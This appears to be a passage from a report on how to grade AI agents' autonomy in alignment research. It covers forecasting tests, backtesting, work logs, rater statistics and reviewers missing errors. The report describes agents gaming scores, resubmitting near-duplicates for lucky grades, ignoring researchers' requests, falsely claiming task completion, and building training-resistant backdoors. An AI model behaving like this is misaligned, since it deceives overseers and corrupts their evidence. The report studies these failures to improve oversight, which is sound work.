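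Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the gap may be a different size for current agents. The ideas were also small enough to finish in three months, which makes them much easier to judge than a research direction. But the reviewers' habit of imagining success does not depend on the model's age. A high score from a panel is therefore weak evidence for level 5 until someone has carried out at least some of the proposals.

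The main drawback is cost. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per project before computing and reviews. If 40% of an agent's proposals would lead to something useful, compared with 25% of researchers', a laboratory would need to fund about 150 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At those rates, this would cost about $800,000.

Agents can make small pilot experiments much cheaper. In Kanke's study, proposing and running a set of five experiments cost $15 to $24 on average. A laboratory could afford a pilot for every proposal, including those the panel disliked. But each of Kanke's experiments had at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor, which is enough to expose a bad assumption but not to show that a direction deserves a year of work.

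### Forecasting unpublished experiments

A laboratory can also test an agent's judgement on experiments the laboratory has finished but not published. The agent reads a description without the results and gives a probability for each possible outcome. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The agents in Kanke's study scored 0.192 on their own experiments, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often other experiments had succeeded. Averaging the forecasts of six models gave a slightly better score of 0.179.

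*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether models can predict which research ideas will work better. Models were shown pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a model's safety training, and asked which had worked better. Models without extra training did about as well as guessing. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding papers picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

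On 45 pairs about language processing, the system scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%, no better than chance. The difference is only seven pairs, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each answer, so the result doesn't show that the system has better judgement than a researcher who has thought about a problem for weeks.

Wen and colleagues then tested the system on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects that Si and colleagues had commissioned. The system got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

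This method is easy for a laboratory with many unpublished results, and it produces an answer within hours. But it tests only whether an agent knows what will work. An agent could forecast well and still recommend trivial questions because it can't judge what is worth finding out. An experiment is usually a poor use of money if the agent can predict its result with near certainty.

### Backtesting on a past date

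Backtesting comes closer to testing the choice of questions. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, gives the following procedure:

1. Choose a past date, preferably at least four years ago.
2. Give the system only the literature from before that date and have it propose questions.
3. Freeze the questions so that nobody can edit them.
4. Search the later literature for papers related to each question.
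5. Judge whether those papers answered the question, made progress on it, asked it independently or ignored it.

The literature already exists, so this approach mainly requires computing and the judges' time. Mao tried it in astronomy with 125 questions from each of several methods. Later papers took up 96% of the questions from a language model, but also 73% of those a program made from random templates, so being taken up is an easy standard to meet. Later papers fully answered only 15% of the model's questions, compared with 39% of those from methods that started from the structure of the earlier evidence.

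The judging is also unreliable. Two people labelled the same 90 items, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Leading models agreed with each other much more, at 0.60. A laboratory that saw only the models' agreement would trust the labels far too much.

A more basic problem is that the model may already have seen the answer. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) points out that restricting a model to old papers does not remove what it learned from newer ones in training. *HindSight* (2026) compares a model's ideas with papers published after June 2023, but the model's training data ran to December 2023. *HindSight* calls this six-month gap a safety margin, but it is an overlap, so the model could have been trained on the first six months of the papers used to grade it.

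It is difficult to check whether a model already knows about later work. *IdeaScientist* (2026) tested five models on ten later papers each and found no sign that the models knew the papers, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove they didn't. A model can also benefit without remembering any particular paper, because knowing which methods later became popular will make its predictions look good. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that ordinary tests for leaked answers largely miss this.

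Asking a model whether it has seen a paper before can also give a wrong answer. *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research* (2026) describes a test in which models had to predict the hidden experiments in four alignment papers. Two models reported recognising a paper that came out after their training data ended. A second check asked the models to name each paper's authors, but several scored a point for "Li" or "Wang", which are common enough surnames to guess.

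The only sure remedy is to use questions about the real future. Mao froze 200 questions in August 2026 and will score them against papers from 2027 to 2030, but the models that wrote the questions will be obsolete by then. A laboratory can get a quicker answer from its private records. It gives an agent everything up to a date after the agent's training ended, then compares the agent's advice with what the team later found. But any backtest favours questions that people went on to study, and in alignment research the best proposal may be about a problem that everyone else ignored.

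### Whether choosing problems will remain a human strength

Many researchers regard choosing problems as the part of research that AI will take over last. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, who all expected automation over the following five years to focus on work such as coding and debugging. They thought setting a research direction took little time but was crucial to a project's productivity. These were only opinions, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

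Newer evidence supports this. Of the experiments that Kanke's agents proposed, 44% matched lists of obvious follow-ups, and only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, all four larger models wrote down the same check first, whether each worked alone or as a team. Kanke also cites a spring 2026 assessment in which METR found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas. This fits the small share of high-level planning in the output of OpenAI's agents.

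Anthropic calls research taste a human advantage "for now", but suggests that AI systems may eventually acquire it, as they did the ability to explain jokes. The best evidence for this is how much models improve with the right training or information. Wen and colleagues' system improved from near chance to 77% accuracy. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reports that a model trained on citation counts could also judge papers from later years and unfamiliar fields. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, giving models the lessons of earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27.

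Baig and colleagues also expect that future models could close the gap they measured. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, they found that Claude Fable 5 agreed with researchers 69% of the time. Choosing between such proposals is closer to a level 5 decision than choosing between two answers to the same question, although it still doesn't involve deciding what a team should drop.

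Both sides rely on imperfect substitutes for good judgement. Agreement with researchers is a doubtful standard when the researchers disagree so much, and laboratories may reserve agenda-setting for people out of caution rather than because agents do it badly. Citations measure what a field already values, so a model that learned to judge research from citations might be least useful to an alignment team when the field has overlooked something.

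Given the recent gains, the gap may not last, particularly in predicting which experiments will work. But none of this evidence justifies a level 5 grade today, because nobody has followed an agent's recommendations across several projects and compared the outcomes with those of the work it advised against.

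## Setting a grade from records of real work

A laboratory that uses agents every day already has logs of thousands of real tasks. These logs can support a grade at levels 1 to 4 without a staged test, and they show how the agent performs under ordinary conditions. Strong test results don't always carry over to everyday work. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that in November 2026 it tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

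Records of real work come from uncontrolled conditions. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, helped when it suited them, and often didn't record it. The grader has to reconstruct what happened by sampling the tasks, recording every intervention and its kind, and rating what the agent did by itself. The grader also has to report the distribution of ratings, since an average would hide the low ones.

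### Drawing the sample

A task should run from the researcher's request to the point where somebody used the result or gave up. It may take several sessions. If a researcher abandons a session and starts again with a better prompt, a grader who looks only at the last session will count a failure as a success.

The grader should draw tasks at random from everything the agent started, not from transcripts that a safety monitor has flagged. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends the 50 or so most urgent to people. Those 50 are useful for finding danger, but grading from them would make the agent's ordinary work look much worse than it is.

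Each row of the agent's profile also needs its own sample. Suppose an agent did 1,000 tasks last month, of which 900 were restarting crashed runs and 100 were interpreting experiments. A random sample of 40 would include only about four interpretations, so the result would mostly show how well the agent restarts runs.

### What counts as help

The person who assigns a task can help the agent a great deal before it starts. A supervisor in the study of first-year doctors admitted to planting a seed in the junior's head before the visit, and a carefully written prompt does the same for an agent. A prompt that states the goal, the budget and where to find the data is just an assignment. If it also names the confound to look for, the agent can't get credit for finding it. People tend to improve prompts after failed attempts, so a polished prompt may contain several decisions that the agent got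 wrong earlier.

Researchers also help when they throw away failed runs. If an agent produces an acceptable report 60% of the time, and a researcher runs it three times and keeps the best report, the report they keep will be acceptable 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). The researcher's ability to recognise a good report accounts for the difference. The grader should therefore rate all three runs, or one picked at random.

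In the example experiment on honesty training, the grader might count help like this:

| Kind of help | Example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair or plain fact | Someone restarts a machine or tells the agent where the prompts are | Log it, but don't hold it against the agent |
| Approval | Someone approves the next training run and changes nothing | Log it; treat a refusal as a correction |
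| Detailed prompt | The request says to check whether refusals explain any fall in deception | Give no credit for finding the confound |
| Correction | Someone points out that the conclusion ignores the refusals | Count the interpretation as acceptable only with help |
| Rescue | Someone rewrites the conclusion before filing the report | Rate the agent's last version, not the filed one |
| Selection | Someone keeps the best of three reports | Rate every run, including the discarded ones |

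An intervention doesn't prove that the agent needed one. Some researchers interrupt out of habit, and an agent that works for them would look as dependent as Karen, the chemist whose supervisor overruled her ideas. The rater should read the log up to the intervention and judge what the agent was about to do. If the researcher stepped in before the agent had shown what it would do, the task is no evidence either way.

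A log without interventions can be just as misleading, because it may only mean that nobody was watching. The rater still has to check the work before calling it acceptable.

### Anthropic's index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) is the largest published attempt to rate agents' real work. It proposes three things for the public to follow: how much of AI research and development AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

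IT之家 reports that, for the first of these, Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. It sorted the tasks into 542 groups at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude investigated how the work gets done and how much of it AI does. A separate Claude model then assigned ratings on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

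In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

Starting from what staff worked on is a strength because it brings in tasks that nobody would think to put in a benchmark. The sample is also large. If every task falls into one of the 378 narrowest groups, each group has about 40 tasks on average, which is enough for a rough estimate. But sampling documents probably misses some work that leaves little trace, such as a conversation in which two researchers drop an idea, and researchers make many of their decisions in such conversations.

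The index also isn't a research-autonomy grade. When an AI "leads" on Epoch AI's scale, a person still supervises, corrects and approves its work. Claude could lead a task that a researcher corrected five times, and the 26% would include it alongside tasks that needed no correction. To turn the index into a grade, Anthropic would also have to record the interventions and judge whether the results were good.

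Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, and have them monitor such measurements. The evaluators could start by rating a few hundred of the same tasks by hand, since a Claude model that rates Claude's work may share its blind spots.

### How much agreement is luck

Claude's ratings exactly matched those of Anthropic's staff 59% of the time, while pairs of staff matched each other 35% of the time. Raters who use the same few levels will often match by chance, and neither percentage shows how often, so these figures don't establish that Claude is a better rater than the staff.

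Here is an illustration with shares close to those in the index. Suppose two raters each put 26% of tasks at "leads", 64% at "collaborates" and 10% at lower levels, but hand out these ratings without looking at the tasks. They would still match

0.26² + 0.64² + 0.10² = 0.49,

or 49% of the time. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far the raters got from chance towards perfect agreement:

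κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With 59% observed and 49% by chance, κ is 0.20. In other words, the raters covered only a fifth of the distance.

These shares are assumed, not the real shares that each rater used, and the staff's ratings show that the choice of shares affects the result. The staff agreed 35% of the time, which would be worse than the 49% expected by chance under these shares. They probably spread their ratings over more levels than the illustration assumes. If they used four levels equally often, they would match by chance 25% of the time, and their κ would be 0.13, which is poor agreement but above chance.

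Luck could also explain why Claude matched the staff better than they matched each other. Suppose each staff member rates 55% of tasks "collaborates" and gives three other ratings to 20%, 15% and 10% of tasks. If they assign these ratings at random, two of them will match on about 38% of tasks. A program that always answers "collaborates" will match each of them on 55%. Claude may well have done something better, such as settling on the rating that most staff would find reasonable, but we can't tell from the two percentages alone.

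A laboratory that rates its own logs should publish the full table of how often two raters chose each pair of levels. Anyone can then calculate κ and see whether raters who disagree usually differ by one level or by three. The laboratory should publish a separate table for each kind of task, because agreement on crashed runs is weak evidence of agreement on experiments.

### OpenAI's record of interventions

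In its September 2026 report, OpenAI defines its automated research intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition is mostly about how long the tasks are. If people define the task and direct the work, the agent may never have to choose an experiment, so a system could qualify as an intern without a grade above level 1 or 2.

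By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Before June, its agents ran for less total time than its staff worked. This is a large change in how researchers work, but running time is a poor guide to how much the agents decide or how good their work is.

OpenAI states plainly that people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or pause. That statement is better evidence that people still make the important decisions than the tiny share of high-level planning in the agents' output. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. A decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the code for a minor experiment can run to thousands of lines, so even an agent that planned everything would produce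 mostly code.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have needed for each task. The most useful figure for grading is the intervention rate. People intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. If an agent succeeds on 60 of 100 such tasks and had help with 33 of them, it did only 27 unaided. OpenAI doesn't break the interventions down by kind, so supplying a missing password would count the same as rescuing a failing experiment.

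OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable for tracking a trend, but leaving them out could change a grade a lot. Suppose 24 of 40 tasks succeed, six fail, and ten are unclear. The success rate is 80% without the unclear tasks, 60% if they all failed, and 85% if they all succeeded. In alignment research, the unclear tasks are likely to be the ones that call for interpretation, so a grader should report how many there were and have people review some of them.

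### Asking the staff

A survey takes much less time than reading logs. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so in its February 2026 risk report Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that the model could not automate research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it.

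METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey could not support this conclusion. Its most serious objections would apply even to a much larger survey than this one, which had 16 respondents. The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so somebody who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as somebody who thought it was 45%.

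METR also doubted that staff can judge such things accurately. In an earlier randomised trial it ran, experienced software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. According to METR researcher Thomas Kwa, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. This was partly because they were inexperienced with AI tools, whereas Anthropic's staff have plenty of experience. Still, people who are wrong about how much AI helps them today may not be much better at predicting whether it could replace a colleague in three months.

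METR considered several other problems minor. Respondents could tell from the survey's title that it was about a safety threshold, and one heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 respondents initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR treated this miscount as a significant issue in its original review, but dropped it from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

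METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The survey result therefore appears to be correct, but it would probably have been the same for a considerably more capable model.

The review also points out a gap in Anthropic's question, which was whether AI could take over research completely. An agent that carried out every experiment and analysis while people chose the direction would fall short of that, yet it could speed up AI development enormously. Asking about each level of autonomy separately would have covered this case.

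METR recommends offering a lower answer option, such as "below 1%", or letting respondents give any percentage. It also recommends neutral wording, more respondents, and a record of how long each person had used the model. A survey with these changes could help a grader find tasks to look at, but it can't replace the logs, because staff may remember a striking success and forget the four prompts that came before it.

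### Counting output

Lines of code are easy to count and tempting to use as a measure of autonomy. Anthropic reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa tried to work out what this implies for research. If coding used to take a share *β* of researchers' time, code output has grown by a factor *M*, and AI helps with nothing else, then a simple economic model puts the growth in a researcher's output at

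*M*^*β*.

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, it is about 2.8.

Kwa lists reasons why the true figure may be lower. AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4, and putting 4.4 into the same formula gives about 2.1. Researchers may also be producing code that hardly matters, such as a results viewer web page they would never have built by hand. Kwa still settles on about 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree.

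Self-reports aren't enough to settle a grade. In a March 2026 Anthropic survey, the median answer was a fourfold increase in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's claim that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observes. It guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough.

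METR had much better access when it returned to Anthropic in the autumn. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examined internal performance data and staffing records, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's central estimate was that models were improving at about twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

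All of this matters a great deal for judging how fast AI is advancing, but it is nearly useless for grading an agent's autonomy, because a company can double its pace with agents that follow detailed instructions very quickly.

### Records worth keeping

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 or so metrics for companies, governments and outside groups. Several describe the whole company, such as the number of researchers, the distribution of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes on capital instead of labour. Others could go straight into a grader's file:

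| Metric | How it would help a grader |
|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Shows whether agents influence important choices or only carry them out |
| Researchers' use of time | Exposes "unaided" work that took hours of checking |
| Retrospective studies of oversight | Show which errors the reviewers missed |
| Incidents in which AI subverts controls | Supply failures that may disqualify an agent |
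| Lists of what AI systems may do | Separate what an agent wasn't allowed to do from what it couldn't do |

Chan and colleagues consider the permission lists and records of researchers' time fairly easy to start with, while the retrospective studies take the most work. They stress that the metrics are most useful together. If agents take a larger part in important decisions while people find more defects in the agents' output, that is more worrying than either change alone.

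They recommend tracking safety research separately from work that makes models more capable, which is good advice for grading too. Safety is harder to measure than capability, so safety research may be harder to speed up. A company-wide average could therefore rise for a year while agents get no better at alignment research.

### From forty tasks to a grade

Suppose a laboratory samples 40 tasks in which an agent tested models for deception. Two raters read the logs and agree on the following table. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the share of decisions that the agent makes acceptably without help.

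| Decision | Tasks that tested it | Acceptable unaided | Acceptable with help | Not acceptable | Unaided rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 40 | 39 | 1 | 0 | 98% (87% to over 99%) |
| Interpreting | 40 | 34 | 4 | 2 | 85% (71% to 93%) |
| Choosing the next experiment | 22 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 68% (47% to 84%) |
| Running a project | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 33% (6% to 79%) |

If the laboratory counted every acceptable interpretation as a success, it would report 95% (38 of 40). The unaided rate is 85%, and with only 40 tasks the true rate could easily be 75% or 90%. The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the simplest method when samples are small or rates are close to 100%. For *n* tasks and an observed rate *p*, the limits are

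(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A sample of 160 tasks with the same 85% would narrow the interval to 79–90%. Halving the width takes about four times as much reading.

The grade depends on a pass mark, and no study shows what it should be. The laboratory should choose one before it sees the results. If it requires the lower end of the interval to reach 70%, the agent gets level 2 for this kind of task, but if it requires 75%, the agent gets only level 1. The three projects at level 4 are too few to show whether the agent nearly always needs help or usually doesn't.

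A good rate also can't make up for a disqualifying failure. If the agent had stated even one conclusion that its own figures contradicted, it would lose level 2 whatever the percentage. The six interpretations that fell short must therefore have had milder faults, such as needless warnings about sound results.

Estimating the rate of rare failures takes a larger sample. Suppose the raters check another 20 tasks for serious errors, making 60 in all, and find none. If the true rate of serious errors were *x*, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *x*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when *x* is about 4.9%, so the true rate could still plausibly be nearly 5%. At that rate, an agent that does 1,000 tasks a month would make about 50 serious errors a month. The upper limit after *n* tasks without a serious error is roughly 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such tasks. These limits assume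 that the raters notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the true rate could be almost 10% even if they find none in 60 tasks.

Tasks from the same project provide less information than the formula assumes, because they share code, data and often the same misunderstanding. Suppose the 40 tasks come from four projects with ten tasks each, and the correlation between results within a project is 0.2. The sample then provides about as much information as 40/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or 14, independent tasks. The interval for interpreting widens to roughly 60–96%, so the agent would no longer reach even the 70% mark. Sampling two tasks from each of 20 projects would avoid most of this loss for about the same amount of reading.

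The interval also doesn't account for disagreement between raters. If one rater passes 34 of 40 interpretations and another passes 29 of the same 40, the pass rate is either 85% or 73% for the same work. The raters should therefore record their judgements separately before discussing them, and the laboratory should publish both totals.

For this agent, the profile entry might read: "Testing models for deception with prompts: level 2. Interpretations acceptable unaided in 34 of 40 tasks from 20 projects (71–93%); no serious error found in 60. Raters initially passed 34 and 31." The entry should also give the dates, the versions of the model and its software, and a copy of the standard prompt, so that somebody can check whether the grade still applies after the model, software or prompt changes.

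## Why errors in alignment work can escape the grader

The tests for the five levels all depend on somebody eventually recognising a mistake. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research contains important mistakes that neither the agents nor their reviewers would recognise. Their argument doesn't depend on intent to deceive, since they assume throughout that no agent is "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective).

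Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, imagine a company that uses each generation of agents to study how to make the next one safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its own successor. The argument that this could go badly wrong has four steps:

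1. The assessment depends on hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criterion of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
2. Agents will make errors on these tasks that reviewers miss, and people will find these errors harder to spot than those of human researchers.
3. Even if every study is sound, somebody can combine the studies into an assessment that is far too confident.
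4. In most fields, later work exposes such errors. In alignment, the company may deploy a dangerous model first.

### How much alignment research people can check

Bowkis and colleagues are worried about tasks on which people tend to be wrong in the same direction. The lack of a precise criterion doesn't by itself make a task hard to supervise, since people recognise buses reliably even though it is difficult to define exactly what a bus looks like. One such task is deciding what a measurement shows about the property that matters. A laboratory can't safely give a model the chance to cause serious harm and see what it does, so it uses substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and has to judge how relevant they are. Another is combining many uncertain results whose errors may be related.

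Their evidence that human judgement fails on such tasks comes mostly from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 forced them to give it up. This shows that a whole field can be wrong, but not how often it happens. Disagreement between experts, like that in Baig and colleagues' study of research proposals, is a slightly different problem. Averaging more reviewers' scores helps when they make different mistakes, but not when they all overlook the same thing.

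The most useful reply to the first step is in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025), which sorts research by how people evaluate it. The examples in this table come from the honesty-training experiment.

| Kind of research | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Raise the model's score on a fixed honesty test | Run the test again, then run a hidden one |
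| Normal science | Find out whether refusals explain the fall in deceptive answers | Compare the responses prompt by prompt, and test what each explanation predicts |
| Conceptual research | Decide whether a model that does well on the 400 prompts will be honest after release | Think and argue about it, because no experiment can settle it in time |

Conceptual research here means work that nobody can test or prove before having to rely on it. Relativity took conceptual insight, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions.

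Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. It has an advantage over biology, since researchers can inspect a model's internals and repeat experiments at the speed of a computer. Carlsmith would automate this part first and use it to improve the methods for checking the rest. Drawing on experience at Anthropic, Leike (2026) similarly argues in *Alignment is not solved* that several areas of alignment already have measures of progress, including the PGR score from the weak-to-strong study.

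These replies narrow the problem a lot, but they do not settle the most important judgement. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Leike says that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress. A measure of progress is useful only to the extent that it tracks the real goal. Anyone can check that a method scored 0.97, but whether that score is good evidence about supervising systems more capable than people is another conceptual question.

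In the online discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, an engineer who verifies AI systems in the physical world made the narrower objection that testers can list the situations that matter and measure how many of them the tests covered. The engineer argued that this is easier to check than a single overall judgement, which seems right for many concrete failures. But the engineer concedes that good coverage doesn't show whether a test is relevant to alignment.

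### Whether reviewers would miss the errors

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' errors would be harder to find than people's. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the errors that survive tend to be those that judges don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the experiment's purpose to the model under test. Agents may eventually rely on arguments that nobody can follow, and they produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

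The point about training matters most, because it implies that human approval becomes less informative the more a company trains on it. It is also the hardest to test. Bowkis and colleagues cite results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of attempts. These results show that agents exaggerate their success, but they include only errors that somebody caught, so they don't show how many go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

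Leike replies that people will be able to read and understand the work of a human-level alignment researcher, since alignment is their own field. But that may not be enough to catch its errors. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it, and points out that people usually rely on both. A detective tends to believe a detailed, consistent alibi, partly because most suspects couldn't invent one. A research report with the same qualities is weaker evidence when it comes from an agent that can write one about anything. Reviewers can also check a flaw that someone points out, but they have no comparable way to check a claim that a study has no flaws.

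Carlsmith, like Bowkis and colleagues, considers using AI systems to help people check the work, for instance by splitting a hard judgement into easier parts or having two systems debate it. Carlsmith doubts that this would let a large team of untrained online workers evaluate new research in string theory. Bowkis and colleagues add that somebody still has to recombine the parts, and that existing methods don't handle parts whose errors are related.

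The last step of the argument, that mistakes may be discovered too late, applies to some errors more than others. Laboratories train and test new models all the time, so they get feedback on ordinary failures such as flattery, but not on failures that appear only once a model is powerful enough to do serious damage. Carlsmith agrees that a laboratory with a critical flaw in its safety case might not get to try again.

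### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026), by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, provides the best evidence on what reviewers miss in practice. It describes three runs. In each, four to six Claude agents worked on one task, usually for about 16 hours. The agents submitted a couple of hundred "findings", each with a hypothesis and a result. A hidden measure scored every submission, and the scores appeared on a leaderboard. The agents could read one another's work.

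To see what an agent was doing, the team copied its conversation partway through the run and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently if this weren't a competition. A grader model then scored how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour matched what the researcher wanted. The team calls this a check-in.

In the first run, agents had to teach a model made-up combinations of features, such as a red dog with a triangle, so that it could fill in a missing one. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, reported that every agent had stayed focused and done valuable work. Through the check-ins, the team found three exceptions that the researcher had missed. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had started optimising for the hidden measure directly. A third had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in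 a row, hoping random variation would give one a higher score. None of this spoiled the overall result.

In the second run, the agents had to install a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they designed harder tests for themselves and eventually found a method that worked. The team considers this its most successful run by far, and suggests that the agents did better because they were no longer trying to raise a score. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one task. The team still had to verify the result, which was difficult because the agents' language had become obscure. For example, an agent wrote that one late submission "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution".

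In the third run, the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing Claude's opinions. Grader models scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had noticed that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so they kept resubmitting it to get a high score by chance. The researchers asked them to try new things, changed the scoring and supplied a different draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting.

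The team then repeated this task with a different Claude model and no interventions. The researcher dismissed the whole second attempt, which was also a mistake. The check-ins showed periods of real work. One agent, for example, restarted with a clean memory and began collecting data from a research forum, but it went back to optimizing for the score as soon as it lost first place.

The researcher was too generous in one run and too harsh in another. The team suspects that people who already have an impression of a run ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find. A grader should therefore pick some log entries at random instead of asking the AI for examples.

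Arcadia Impact says that inspecting everything is time-consuming, but not how many hours the checking took. Even at five minutes each, 200 submissions would take a person almost 17 hours, longer than the run itself.

The team chose these three examples to illustrate its points, so they don't show how often reviewers go wrong. The task in the third run also fixed the conclusion in advance, which may have encouraged the agents to cheat. The check-ins are imperfect because an agent can lie and the question about competition hints at the answer, so the check-ins work best as a guide to which parts of the log to read.

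The repeated runs are relevant to Leike's suggestion to have models replicate the most interesting results many times. Repeating the backdoor task led to the same strategies and conclusion. But repeating the blog task led to the same cheating, and both groups of agents independently chose the same odd statistic, Claude's share of the changes to a piece of testing software, as their main evidence. Replication by similar agents can rule out a lucky result, but it is weak evidence against a mistake that all of them tend to make.

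### Ten studies that share a flaw

Suppose ten studies all find that a model is honest, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Suppose instead that all ten rely on the same grader model, which has a 10% chance of being unable to recognise deception. That one failure would make all ten studies wrong, so the chance that they are all wrong is at least 10%.

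| | Independent errors | One shared grader model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong studies | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one is wrong | 65% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Chance that the model is deceptive, if it was 50% before and all ten studies find it honest | 1 in 3.5 billion | 10% |

A grader who checks the studies one at a time would see no difference between independent and shared errors, because each study is 90% reliable either way. Even a small shared risk is dangerous when the studies are combined. If the grader model the studies share has a 2% chance of being flawed and the rest of each study's 10% risk is independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is still about 2%.

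Readers of AI-generated research have to discount the agreement between studies as well as each study, because their errors may not be independent. In the online discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one commenter argues that people will know some of this research is bad and trust all of it less, so the main problem will be weak evidence, not false confidence. Many readers probably will be this cautious, but they can still become overconfident if they assume that the errors are independent. Suppose a reader makes that assumption and treats each study as only 70% reliable. After ten favourable studies, that reader would put the chance of deception at about 1 in 4,800, when it is really 1 in 10.

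One advantage of shared errors is that a single check can expose all of them. This is why the level 5 agent in the earlier example recommended that two people label a sample of responses before any of the three projects continued.

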